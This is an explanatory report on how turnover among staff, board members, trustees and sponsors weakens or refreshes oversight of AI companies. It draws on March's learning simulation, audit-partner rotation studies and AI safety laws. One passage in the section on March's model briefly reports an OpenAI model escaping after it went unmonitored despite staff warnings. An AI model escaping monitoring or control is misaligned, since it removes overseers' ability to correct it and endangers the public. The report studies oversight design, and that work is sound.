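In early 2023, Meta's Oversight Board appeared to be the only ethics board that could make binding decisions. It rules on whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta funds a trust several years in advance and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a company that contracts with the board's members, so the members don't work for Meta. The board's budget was $20 million a year at the time.

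| Design choice | Meta's Oversight Board | Axon's AI ethics board | Homeland Security board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Binding on individual posts | Advice only | Advice only |
| First members | Chosen through a special formation committee | Appointed by Axon | Appointed by the Secretary |
| Terms | Three years, renewable twice | Not known | Two years, renewable twice, at the Secretary's pleasure |
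| Time | Part-time | Two official meetings a year, plus other contact | Quarterly meetings planned |
| Pay or funding | Reportedly six-figure salaries | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting | Funded through the department |

These choices affect how well a board can withstand turnover. A committee of Meta's Oversight Board selects new members, so the board can replace people who leave without waiting for Meta to decide whether to keep it. With two renewals, a member can serve for nine years and explain the reasons behind old rulings to several sets of newcomers. Pay also affects how much time members can spend learning. An Axon board member who attended both official meetings earned $15,000 a year, which is reasonable for occasional advice but wouldn't pay for close study of the company's products.

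Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a board member should require a special majority and a specific reason, and that a member's decisions should never be grounds for removal. Under the DHS board's rules, by contrast, a new acting secretary could dismiss every member with a single memo.

Meta's board has lasted much longer than most of the others, though we can't tell from one case which feature protected it. It began hearing cases in 2020, had 22 members in 2023 and was still issuing decisions in 2025. The board could overrule Meta on a single post but couldn't stop the company from rewriting its policies. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on what people could post, and that April the board criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily.

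An AI company might find a similar board harder to accept. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a new model could cost its developer a lot of money. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give up that much control. Anthropic has given some control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect company directors, while OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council can only advise.

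### Whether turnover ended any of these bodies

None of these bodies clearly ended because its members gradually left. All eight members of the CDEI board were still in place at its last meeting, and seven attended. Axon's board had added members, and its last major vote was well attended. ATEAC and the DHS board did not last long enough for gradual turnover to matter. In most cases the sponsor decided to end the arrangement. Axon did not, but its decision to bypass its board set off the resignations.

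Gradual turnover alone can't end a board while its sponsor keeps filling empty seats, but the board shrinks quickly if the sponsor stops. A board of twelve that loses 30% of its members each year and doesn't replace them will have about six after two years and four after three. Something like this could be happening to NAIAC, but outsiders can't tell how many seats are empty because there is no public list of members.

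Turnover among the CDEI's sponsors seems to have done more damage. A former senior official told The Record that by the time the CDEI was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, its purpose had become much less clear to the government. Those ministers had inherited a center that others designed, and the official said they "weren't invested in what we were doing". AI ethics staff risk the same loss of influence when an executive who supports them leaves.

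The CDEI board also changed chairs. Dunn joined the board in November 2018 and became chair in September 2021, according to *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (Dunn, 2023). She left in early 2023, and Lawrence served as interim chair until the board closed. The government may not have wanted to appoint a permanent chair to a board with only months left, in which case the vacancy reflected the government's fading interest. Dunn's departure could also have deprived the board of its most experienced advocate. But the government had already changed the center's role and the makeup of its board in 2021, according to the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), so its plans for the center were shifting well before she left.

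Changes of government played an even clearer part in the United States. The Trump administration rescinded the executive order behind the DHS board and dismissed its members, and NAIAC appears to have stopped meeting at about the same time. But GAO notes that Trump also re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025, so a change of leadership doesn't always mean fewer advisers. Stable leadership doesn't protect a board either, since Smith ran Axon throughout.

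These cases may make gradual turnover look less harmful than it is. Journalists notice when nine people resign together or a government closes a board, but they rarely report that a professor has stopped attending meetings. A board could also lose its most critical members one by one, get milder replacements and still be counted as having survived. Researchers could look for this at Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes its decisions, by comparing how often it overruled the company before and after its membership changed. They would need to account for changes in the cases it chose to hear.

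## When replacing people makes oversight better

Replacing an experienced reviewer can improve oversight. Someone who has reviewed the same company for ten years may have made friends there and find it hard to tell them that a product isn't ready. Long service can also make reviewers less attentive. If the same warning comes up before every release and nothing goes wrong, they may stop reading it. And a reviewer who approved a safeguard last year has a reason to approve it again, because rejecting it would suggest that the earlier approval was a mistake.

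Newcomers can improve oversight because they have no past approvals to defend and usually no friends to disappoint. A less obvious argument for turnover is that newcomers help even though they know less than the people they replace.

### March's model of learning

The organization theorist James March made this argument with a computer simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief of +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. The organization also has a code, meaning the beliefs built into its rules, norms and procedures, which starts at 0 on every fact. At an AI company, one of the facts might be whether a certain test still catches dangerous models, and the code might include a rule to rely on that test.

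Two things happen in each period:

- People absorb the code. Where the code takes a position and someone disagrees with it, that person switches to the code's position with probability p₁, the socialization rate.
- The code changes to match better-informed people, meaning those whose beliefs are right about more facts than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, it may change. The chance that it stays the same is (1−p₂)^k, where k is the number in this group who disagree minus the number who agree.

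Suppose seven people are better informed than the code, and five of them disagree with it about a test while two agree. Then k is 3, and if p₂ is 0.5, the code has an 87.5% chance of changing.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly, so the code can improve only through people who disagree with it and happen to be right. Fast socialization removes that disagreement. A newcomer with a correct but unorthodox belief has a 0.1% chance of still holding it after three periods in which the code hasn't changed if p₁ is 0.9, compared with 73% if p₁ is 0.1. Fast learners know more at first, because the code is usually more accurate than any one person, but the organization loses what they could have taught it. March found that organizations ended up knowing the most when people absorbed the code slowly and the code changed quickly.

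He then added turnover. In each period, everyone has the same chance of leaving, and each person who leaves gets a replacement with random beliefs. The average person then knows less, because newcomers know less than veterans. The effect on the code depends on the socialization rate. Where people absorbed the code slowly, turnover made it less accurate after 20 periods, but where they absorbed it quickly, moderate turnover made it more accurate. Newcomers can improve the code because they are occasionally right about something it has wrong, whereas most of what veterans know is already in it.

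Turnover matters most when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. With no turnover, everyone eventually agrees with the code, and nobody is left to correct it when the facts change. If every belief is correct at that point, the average share still correct after t periods is (1 + 0.96^t) / 2, or 75% after 17 periods and 56% after 50, when guessing would give 50%. When March replaced about a tenth of the people in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organizations to his simulation, also found that a low rate of turnover helps and partly makes up for fast socialization.

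### What the model leaves out

March's simulation has the correct answers built in, so it can pick out the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the organization's shared ones. A company can't do this. Safety reviewers rarely find out who was right, so a newcomer's correct objection looks the same as a mistaken one.

Fresh views help little if the organization doesn't act on them, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Yet two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier. In March's terms, some people already had the more accurate belief but the organization's code didn't change, and hiring more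 people like them would not have solved that.

March's model also treats a person as a list of beliefs, so when someone leaves, the organization doesn't lose working relationships or the memory of why it made a decision. The simulation in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* captures more of that loss. The recruits in March's model arrive with random beliefs, whereas real managers choose whom to hire. He warned that turnover would be much less useful if recruits already thought like the organization.

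Organizations can also keep disagreement alive without turnover. In another version of the simulation, March mixed people who absorbed the code quickly with people who absorbed it slowly. These organizations learned more than ones where everyone absorbed it at the mixed group's average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the gain, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had much reason to learn slowly. This suggests that protecting stubborn reviewers may serve a company better than replacing agreeable ones.

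### Rotation in financial auditing

Some of the best measurements of what happens when a reviewer changes come from financial auditing. Auditors check the accounts of the companies that pay them and rely on those companies' staff for information. A lead partner at the audit firm runs each audit, and a review partner checks the work. US rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require both partners to leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. Previously, lead partners could stay for seven years and return after two.

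Some of the strongest evidence for rotation comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied audit adjustments, the corrections to a client's accounts that result from an audit. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in a new partner's first year after a mandatory rotation, as one would expect from a fresh look, and also in the departing partner's last year. Departing partners have no fresh perspective, but they know a successor will soon review their work. If that explains the increase, rotation has some of its benefit before anyone has moved. ACCA (2018), an accountancy body, reports that the study found no evidence of new partners reversing their predecessors' final adjustments, so the extra first-year corrections were not just disagreements between the two.

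Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found much less benefit in the United States. They used confidential data from the audit regulator, the PCAOB, on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, including 3,852 changes of lead partner. Their main tests compared each client with itself at different points in a partner's term. Signs of manipulated profits, audit faults and most of their other measures had no clear link to how long the partner had served. The exception was restatements (corrections to published accounts), which clients announced more often in the two years after a rotation, possibly because new partners were finding old errors.

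The study was large enough to detect fairly small effects. Its test of accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash flow, could have detected a yearly change of 0.07% of a client's assets. The only sign that long service does harm was weak. Audit firms' own inspections found major faults in 8.8% of the audits they examined, and the rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure, but that increase could easily have been due to chance.

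The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. The adjustments in the Chinese study are errors that auditors caught, while most of the American measures concern errors that got through. American auditors also face strict inspections and expensive lawsuits, which may keep them careful whether or not they rotate. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to slip, and their data can't show what would happen if a partner stayed for fifteen. The earlier studies they cite conflict, finding that mandatory rotation made audits better, made them worse or had no effect.

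The American data also show that the effect depends on how the change happens:

| Change | What Gipper and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Lead partner reaches the five-year limit | More hours of work in the first year, little change in quality |
| Lead and review partners change together | More restatement announcements and more reports of weak controls at the client in the first year |
| Client changes audit firm | More reports of weak controls in the first year, and more faults in the audit itself |
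| Lead partner leaves early for an identifiable reason, such as retirement | No clear change in quality |
| Lead partner leaves early for no identifiable reason | More restatements and more faults in the audit in the year before the change |

The faults after a change of firm could be mistakes that new reviewers make while they learn, though clients that change firms may already have been in trouble. The reports of weak controls are harder to interpret. Gipper and colleagues see them as a benefit of fresh eyes when the two partners change, but as a likely result of unfamiliarity when the whole firm changes. If a new AI safety reviewer raised more objections than the last one, it would be similarly hard to tell whether the reviewer was noticing more problems or objecting out of unfamiliarity.

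About 38% of the partner changes came before the five-year limit. When the researchers could find no ordinary reason for an early change, it tended to follow poor audits, which suggests that firms were removing some weak partners. Such turnover is a response to bad oversight and may improve it. But a client can also push out a partner for being too strict. Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off its audit of Enron, and KPMG took Ronald Safran off its audit of Xerox after he challenged the company's accounting. Safran later settled a case with US regulators over his own part in the Xerox audits, so a reviewer who is removed for being critical can also have made serious mistakes.

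### Long-serving directors

Directors often serve much longer than audit partners, so research on company boards is more informative about very long service. Huang and Hilary (2018) found in *Zombie Board* that companies' value and profits rose with the average tenure of their outside directors up to a point and then fell. They took this to mean that directors learn on the job for some years, after which their closeness to management outweighs what they have learned.

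A struggling company might also drive its directors away, so Huang and Hilary looked at outside directors who had died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise when a death brought the board's average tenure closer to the best level, and to fall when it moved it further away. This is better evidence that tenure itself matters, because a company's performance is unlikely to cause a sudden death.

*Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* (Dou, Sahgal and Zhang, 2015) is more favorable to veterans. Companies with a larger share of very long-serving independent directors paid their chief executives less, were more likely to replace them after poor results, and were less likely to deliberately misreport earnings. This may be because good companies keep their directors longer. But both studies could be right if a board benefits from having some veterans and suffers when nearly all its directors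 are veterans.

### How planned rotation differs from losing people

A planned rotation has a known date, so the next reviewer can start learning before the last one leaves. Gipper and colleagues found signs of such "shadowing" at larger audit clients, where partners' total hours rose in the final year of a term and the new lead partner needed no extra hours in the first year. They found no sign of it at smaller clients, where new partners had to work more hours after taking over. A reviewer who resigns without warning or loses a job overnight leaves no time for shadowing.

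Replacing someone also goes better if the rest of the team stays. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the study by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, concludes that a transition appears more disruptive when several members of the audit team are new to the client.

A reviewer's rotation date should not depend on their conclusions. A fixed term can protect a critic because managers have less excuse to remove someone early, and less need to if that person will soon leave anyway. If managers can end terms early or decide each year whom to reappoint, they can remove a critic and present it as rotation.

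Rotation does little good if the successor thinks like the predecessor. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors in China cast doubt on whether mandatory rotation works there. A new audit partner who owes their career to the outgoing one may be reluctant to expose that person's mistakes. An AI company could have the same problem if each outgoing reviewer chose a protégé as their successor.

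The best length for a term depends on how quickly the work changes. Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, which would speed up progress further. A reviewer's knowledge of how models behave could then go out of date within a single term. This favors bringing in new people often, but short terms also risk losing knowledge of past decisions, which stays useful for longer.

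### One-year terms at OpenAI

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the leadership of the company's Safety Advisory Group rotated in one-year terms, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". At the time, Sandhini Agarwal had worked at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for two months.

One year is short compared with the five years that a lead audit partner can serve. The partner is new to the client for only the first year of that term, but a one-year chair would be new for the whole term. A chair who had already been an ordinary member would have less to learn, and leadership could preserve more continuity by reappointing some members. But each new chair would still see only a few major releases before handing over.

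The one-year terms still officially applied when OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But Constantin reports that the company is rewriting the framework that sets them, so they may not last.

It is less clear whether the group followed the rule in practice. A one-year term for Agarwal would have ended around February 2026, and she left OpenAI that July. The company doesn't appear to have announced when she gave up the chair or who succeeded her, and version 2 of the framework doesn't name the group's members. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI rotated the post on schedule or lost the group's chair unexpectedly, in the same summer that several other safety leaders left.

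Even if the rotation happened on schedule, OpenAI's leadership would still choose its own advisers. It could use the yearly appointments to bring in people who disagree with it, or to replace a difficult member with an easier one. The US limits on audit partners are less open to such misuse because a regulator sets them.

The changes at the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team look even less like planned rotation, and Constantin relays a report that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. She also notes that splitting up such a team might help, because warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may get a problem fixed sooner.

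Paul Christiano joined the board's Safety and Security Committee that September, which is closer to the kind of turnover March's model supports. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed his "distinct and technically grounded perspective". He was already a public critic of the industry, and he had been away from OpenAI for five years, so he had no recent approvals to defend.

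## Rules and records that keep oversight working when staff change

Newcomers need to know what earlier reviewers decided and why, and they need enough power to act on that knowledge. A measure that provides either is useful only if it still works after the person who runs it leaves. For example, a weekly safety meeting isn't useful in this way if it stops when the manager who organizes it leaves.

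Some measures protect an oversight body's memory, such as a file of past decisions. Others protect its authority, such as a rule that executives can't remove a reviewer without giving a reason. Protecting one doesn't protect the other. For example, the US National AI Advisory Committee left an archive of reports, but it apparently no longer meets. A new chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have the right to review releases from the first day, but might not know how close the group came to rejecting the previous one.

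### Decision files

A decision file should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision. For a release review, it would hold the evidence, the options reviewers rejected, their reasons, any dissent in the dissenter's own words, and the kind of result that would make the reviewers reconsider. Easy approvals should have files too, because ethics boards' minutes usually leave them unexplained.

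An organization's working rules may exist only in its members' heads. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018), which argues for more openness at IRBs, cites a study by Dickert, Emanuel and Grady of how 32 research organizations decided what to pay participants. All but one had rules of thumb, but only 12 had a written policy, so in at least 19 a new member could learn the rules only from a colleague.

Writing reasons down may also improve the decision. The same article cites Reynolds and Richman, who studied US appeals courts in 1981 and argued that judges who have to write their reasons often find weaknesses in them and sometimes change the result. Many unpublished opinions did not meet basic standards, such as giving a rationale. This may be because people explain themselves better when they expect readers, but judges may also leave their simplest cases unpublished because those need less explanation.

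Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has some features of a decision file. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months with its reasoning about the dangers of its models. Staff comment on weaknesses in the draft report. Their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors. An objection can therefore reach the directors even if the person who made it has left.

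Anthropic also promises to share each unredacted report with at least 200 employees. If 30% of them left each year, about 69 of 200 would still be there after three years. They would know what was in the report, though most would not have taken part in the decision.

Records help only if people read them. Anthropic's policy partly solves this problem by requiring each report to cover changes in protections since the last report, any decisions since then to use a powerful new model inside the company, and whether those decisions still look reasonable in light of new information. Someone therefore has to reread old decisions on a schedule, whoever made them. No published study has measured whether this improves the company's decisions.

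Old promises are also easier to check if a company keeps their original wording. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the text of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for attacking its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything that the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program could find together. The company reported reaching the goal in October, about three months early. A successor can compare that report with the original goal, and may also inherit an automated red team that remains after the staff who built it leave.

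The main drawbacks of decision files are the time they take and the legal risk they create. If a model causes harm, a reviewer's written objection could become evidence against the company that overruled the reviewer. IRBs had a similar worry in the early 2000s, when a burst of lawsuits, many filed by one lawyer, named boards and individual members. According to *Opening Closed Doors*, such lawsuits have remained relatively rare, partly because the research regulations don't give participants a right to sue. Some courts have also ruled that the other side in a lawsuit can't demand an IRB's records.

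AI companies can't count on the same protection. They could have lawyers supervise the files to keep them confidential, but then some people who need the files might not be allowed to read them. Even a cautious company could record test results, rejected options and the reasons for a decision without speculating about who would be to blame for an accident.

### Handovers and deputies

In an overlapping handover, the old and new reviewers work together for a while. Signs of shadowing at large audit clients suggest that this helps. A two-month overlap adds less than 6% to the salary cost of a three-year term.

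An overlap is possible only if the company knows in advance that someone is leaving, so it would not have helped with Korbak's sudden dismissal from OpenAI. A permanent deputy offers better protection against sudden exits. If the holder and the deputy each independently have a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 9%. But a company that dismisses or reassigns a whole team will lose both at once.

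Deputies also need to take part in the oversight work. A deputy who never attends a difficult meeting will know little more than an outsider when the person in the post leaves. The two could take turns leading reviews, so that each has made some of the decisions a successor might ask about.

### Published precedents

Organizations can also publish some of their records, so that an internal reorganization can't easily destroy them. In his 2015 book *The Ethics Police?*, Robert Klitzman proposed that institutional review boards publish their decisions and build a body of case law, as courts do. He thought this would give scattered boards a shared institutional memory and save them from repeating one another's work.

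In *Ethics Outside the Box*, Murphy defends the proposal against several objections. Murphy argues that publication would add little work because boards already have to keep minutes and correspondence, and would only need to add a written decision. This seems optimistic, since explaining a decision to strangers is probably the hardest part. Murphy gives a better answer to the worry about rigidity, which is that a board could depart from a precedent as long as it explained why. Boards could protect sensitive details by removing them or by delaying publication until the study ended.

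Publishing only successful applications would also protect researchers, but Murphy concedes that it would make the system less transparent. It would also omit refusals, which applicants are least likely to mention to new reviewers.

There is better evidence for the problem than for Klitzman's solution. Murphy relies on a 2011 review by Abbott and Grady, which found that boards interpreted the same federal rules differently and that one might take a week over a protocol while another took more than 30 weeks. Nobody appears to have tested whether publication narrows such differences. Maryland could be a place to test this, because its law requires IRBs to show their final minutes, with confidential parts removed, to anyone who asks, within 30 days of the request. But the test would be weak if the minutes contain few reasons.

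The Confidentiality Advisory Group in England and Wales is closer to a working system of precedents. It advises on requests to use confidential patient information without consent, and it publishes its minutes. A subgroup can review applications that fit a category the group has already settled. New members inherit a list of settled questions as well as the past cases. This probably saves time, but there is no good evidence on whether it has kept the group's advice consistent as members changed.

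These systems need a way to correct old mistakes. In *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, Schaefer, Laurie and colleagues (2020) discuss the test of whether research without consent is in the public interest, which is as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". They favor well-defined criteria that committees regularly review and amend. They also warn that applicants have reason to exaggerate how much good their research will do. Publishing precedents could make this worse at an AI company, because a product team could copy the arguments from the last successful application.

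Shared precedents can also make agreement less informative. *Opening Closed Doors* mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more reliable than a single decision maker if each member judges independently and is right more than half the time. Suppose five boards each have a 60% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time, even though all five agree. AI companies that adopt one another's safety decisions would run the same risk.

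### Terms and limits on removal

Records can't protect reviewers whom management wants to replace. Fixed terms give them some security, but it matters when the terms end. Suppose a board has nine members who each serve a single three-year term, and nobody leaves early. The table shows how many members have at least a year's experience just after each annual changeover.

| Time | Three terms end each year | All nine terms end together |
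|---|---|---|
| Start of a cycle | 6 | 0 |
| One year later | 6 | 9 |
| Two years later | 6 | 9 |
| Three years later | 6 | 0 |

Staggering terms prevents a year in which no board member has prior experience, but it doesn't increase total experience, because both boards average six experienced members over a full cycle. Allowing reappointment would help the second board, but only if the sponsor chose to keep some members.

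Staggered terms also slow down a sponsor that wants a friendlier board. If all the terms end together, the sponsor can replace everyone at once. With staggered terms, it can replace only three members in the first round and must wait another year to replace a majority. If it stops filling seats instead, the board would still have six members after one year and three after two.

Companies have long used staggered board terms to resist hostile takeovers, and Anthropic plans to use them too. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on the company's October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. The change will happen only after most of the seven cofounders have left and their special voting shares no longer exist. If the board still has seven seats then, at least four directors will carry over at each election.

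But a poor director also stays longer. Most large US companies now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Being slow to respond may help an oversight body when the sponsor is impatient, but hurt it when its members have become careless or too friendly with management.

Terms offer little protection if the sponsor can end them early, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its AI board. Limits on removal, such as the special majority and specific reason that Schuett and colleagues recommend, strengthen that protection but also make it harder to remove someone who is bad at the job. One compromise for company staff would be to let management dismiss an employee for misconduct but require the board to hear the reason and consent before management ends that person's role in reviewing releases.

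### Named offices and protected budgets

Assigning a duty to a named office keeps someone responsible for it after the current holder leaves. Anthropic's policy commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of broken rules and interprets the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the post to the first version of the policy in 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness team, by contrast, had no publicly known head for most of a year.

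Anthropic has kept its post of Responsible Scaling Officer through at least one change of holder. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, who stayed on as chief technology officer. At the time of the handover, Anthropic acknowledged that in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy it had completed some evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to document its work. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk, and it began looking for a head of responsible scaling.

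But this was an easy handover. Both men were cofounders, so Kaplan already had influence and could ask McCandlish about past decisions. The sudden departure of an officer whose successor came from outside would be a harder test. The policy's governance section sets no term for the officer, no limit on removal and no handover procedure. It does allow complaints about the officer's conduct to go to a board member.

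The office has also outlasted some of the rules it was meant to apply. In the first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, it promises delays in narrower situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

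Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions of the policy by July, with marked-up copies. A new officer can use these to trace how the rules changed, but doing so doesn't restore an earlier promise. The officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

Reviewers also need money and computing power. Anthropic's officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but no amount is specified. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team showed that specifying an amount is not enough. To survive turnover, a budget should belong to an office that will outlast its current staff, and someone outside management should check that payments are made on a set schedule. The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board comes close to this arrangement. The drawback is that a protected budget may keep funding tests that no longer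 matter.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal authority than any AI company's advisory board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five people with no financial stake in the company who can elect and remove some of its directors. That power covered one director in 2023 and now covers a majority of the board.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) explains the trust's design, which the three writers helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Anthropic chose the first trustees, but the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers regularly reconsider them. They can ask for any information they reasonably need for their work, though the company can withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data. These rights belong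 to whoever holds the seat, so a new trustee has them immediately.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether to reappoint them. If management decided, the short terms would be a serious weakness, because the company could let the whole body lapse, as the UK government did with its data ethics board. Even under the current rule, a majority of the trustees could, within a year, drop a colleague who disagreed with them.

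The membership has changed often:

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zachary Robinson, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano start | 5 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Matheny and Christiano leave | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
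| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Only Shah, the chair, remains of the original five trustees, equivalent to losing about 40% a year. With so few people, that rate could easily be due to chance. Still, when Stubbs arrived, two of the four trustees had served for three months or less. Anyone who wants to know why the Trust made a decision in 2024 can ask only one sitting trustee. Bahl and Robinson might still help. When they left, Anthropic (2026) credited them with contributing significantly to the Trust's role in governing the company.

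The trustees' expertise has changed too. Christiano, an alignment researcher, was one of the founding trustees. The current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chair and an astrophysicist. Anthropic has emphasized that Bernanke's experience will help it understand the economic effects of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, notes that Stubbs has led large scientific projects and advises the US government on defense and technology. The current trustees may ask good questions about how the company weighs evidence, but none of them is known for research on controlling AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, comments that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

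Cuéllar left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Anthropic announced. Having someone in management who knows how the trustees think could help the two sides work together. But his exit raised a different problem, because trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and one who might want a job there has a reason to avoid angering it. There is no sign that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. A waiting period between serving on the Trust and working for the company would remove the doubt, but it would also put off some good candidates.

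A vacancy on the company's board also shows how turnover can weaken a formal power without any change in the rules. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust elects four of the seven directors, but as of 7 October one of those seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders. If they split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break the tie. The Trust had therefore lost its majority among sitting directors for more than four months because nobody had filled the seat. It isn't known whether this changed the result of any vote, and directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them.

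Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, states that directors elected by the Trust make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", a term that counts seats rather than people. A deadline for filling vacancies would help preserve that majority in practice, as would a rule that the Trust's remaining directors keep the votes of an empty seat.

Other shareholders can also limit the Trust. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise over time. By Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which will run the company once enough founders have left. Turnover among the founders would then give an oversight body more power, but how well it could use that power would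 depend on what its trustees had learned by then.

### What the law requires

GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on company safety frameworks. These laws make it harder for companies to drop some of their promises when the people who made them leave.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses internal governance to ensure the framework is carried out and how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it removes sensitive information from a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. These clauses preserve the reasons for changing a framework, but they don't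 require a record of each release decision.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

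This protects both memory and authority, since it lets a departing reviewer pass on a warning and makes a critic harder to remove. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators as protected recipients. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak over how he communicated with METR, as he says, this part of the law probably wouldn't cover those conversations by themselves. Extending it to evaluators that a company has formally engaged would cover them, though companies would want limits on which secrets employees could share.

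Anthropic's policy also lets staff report violations anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it gives the board quarterly updates. The company promises that no agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that a non-disparagement clause exists. Both issues came up in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork. A company policy is easier to change than a statute, however.

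New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees will have to rely on the state's general labor law, which protects those who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

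Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes furthest on outside audits. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits could help with turnover because auditors can ask about a test that has disappeared even if everyone who ran it has left. To notice that the test is missing, they will need access to earlier audits and a stable team of their own. Anthropic already promises a roughly annual outside review, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

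The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most to do with staffing. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories must assign clear responsibility for overseeing and managing severe risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must not retaliate against workers who report such risks to the authorities, and must remind workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

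The code requires companies to keep key documents on a model for at least ten years after its release. If 30% of staff leave each year, the person who wrote a given document has about a 3% chance of still being there after ten years. The document therefore has to make sense without its author. The code lists what the documents should contain, such as evaluations and safety measures, but this will help only if companies also explain their choices.

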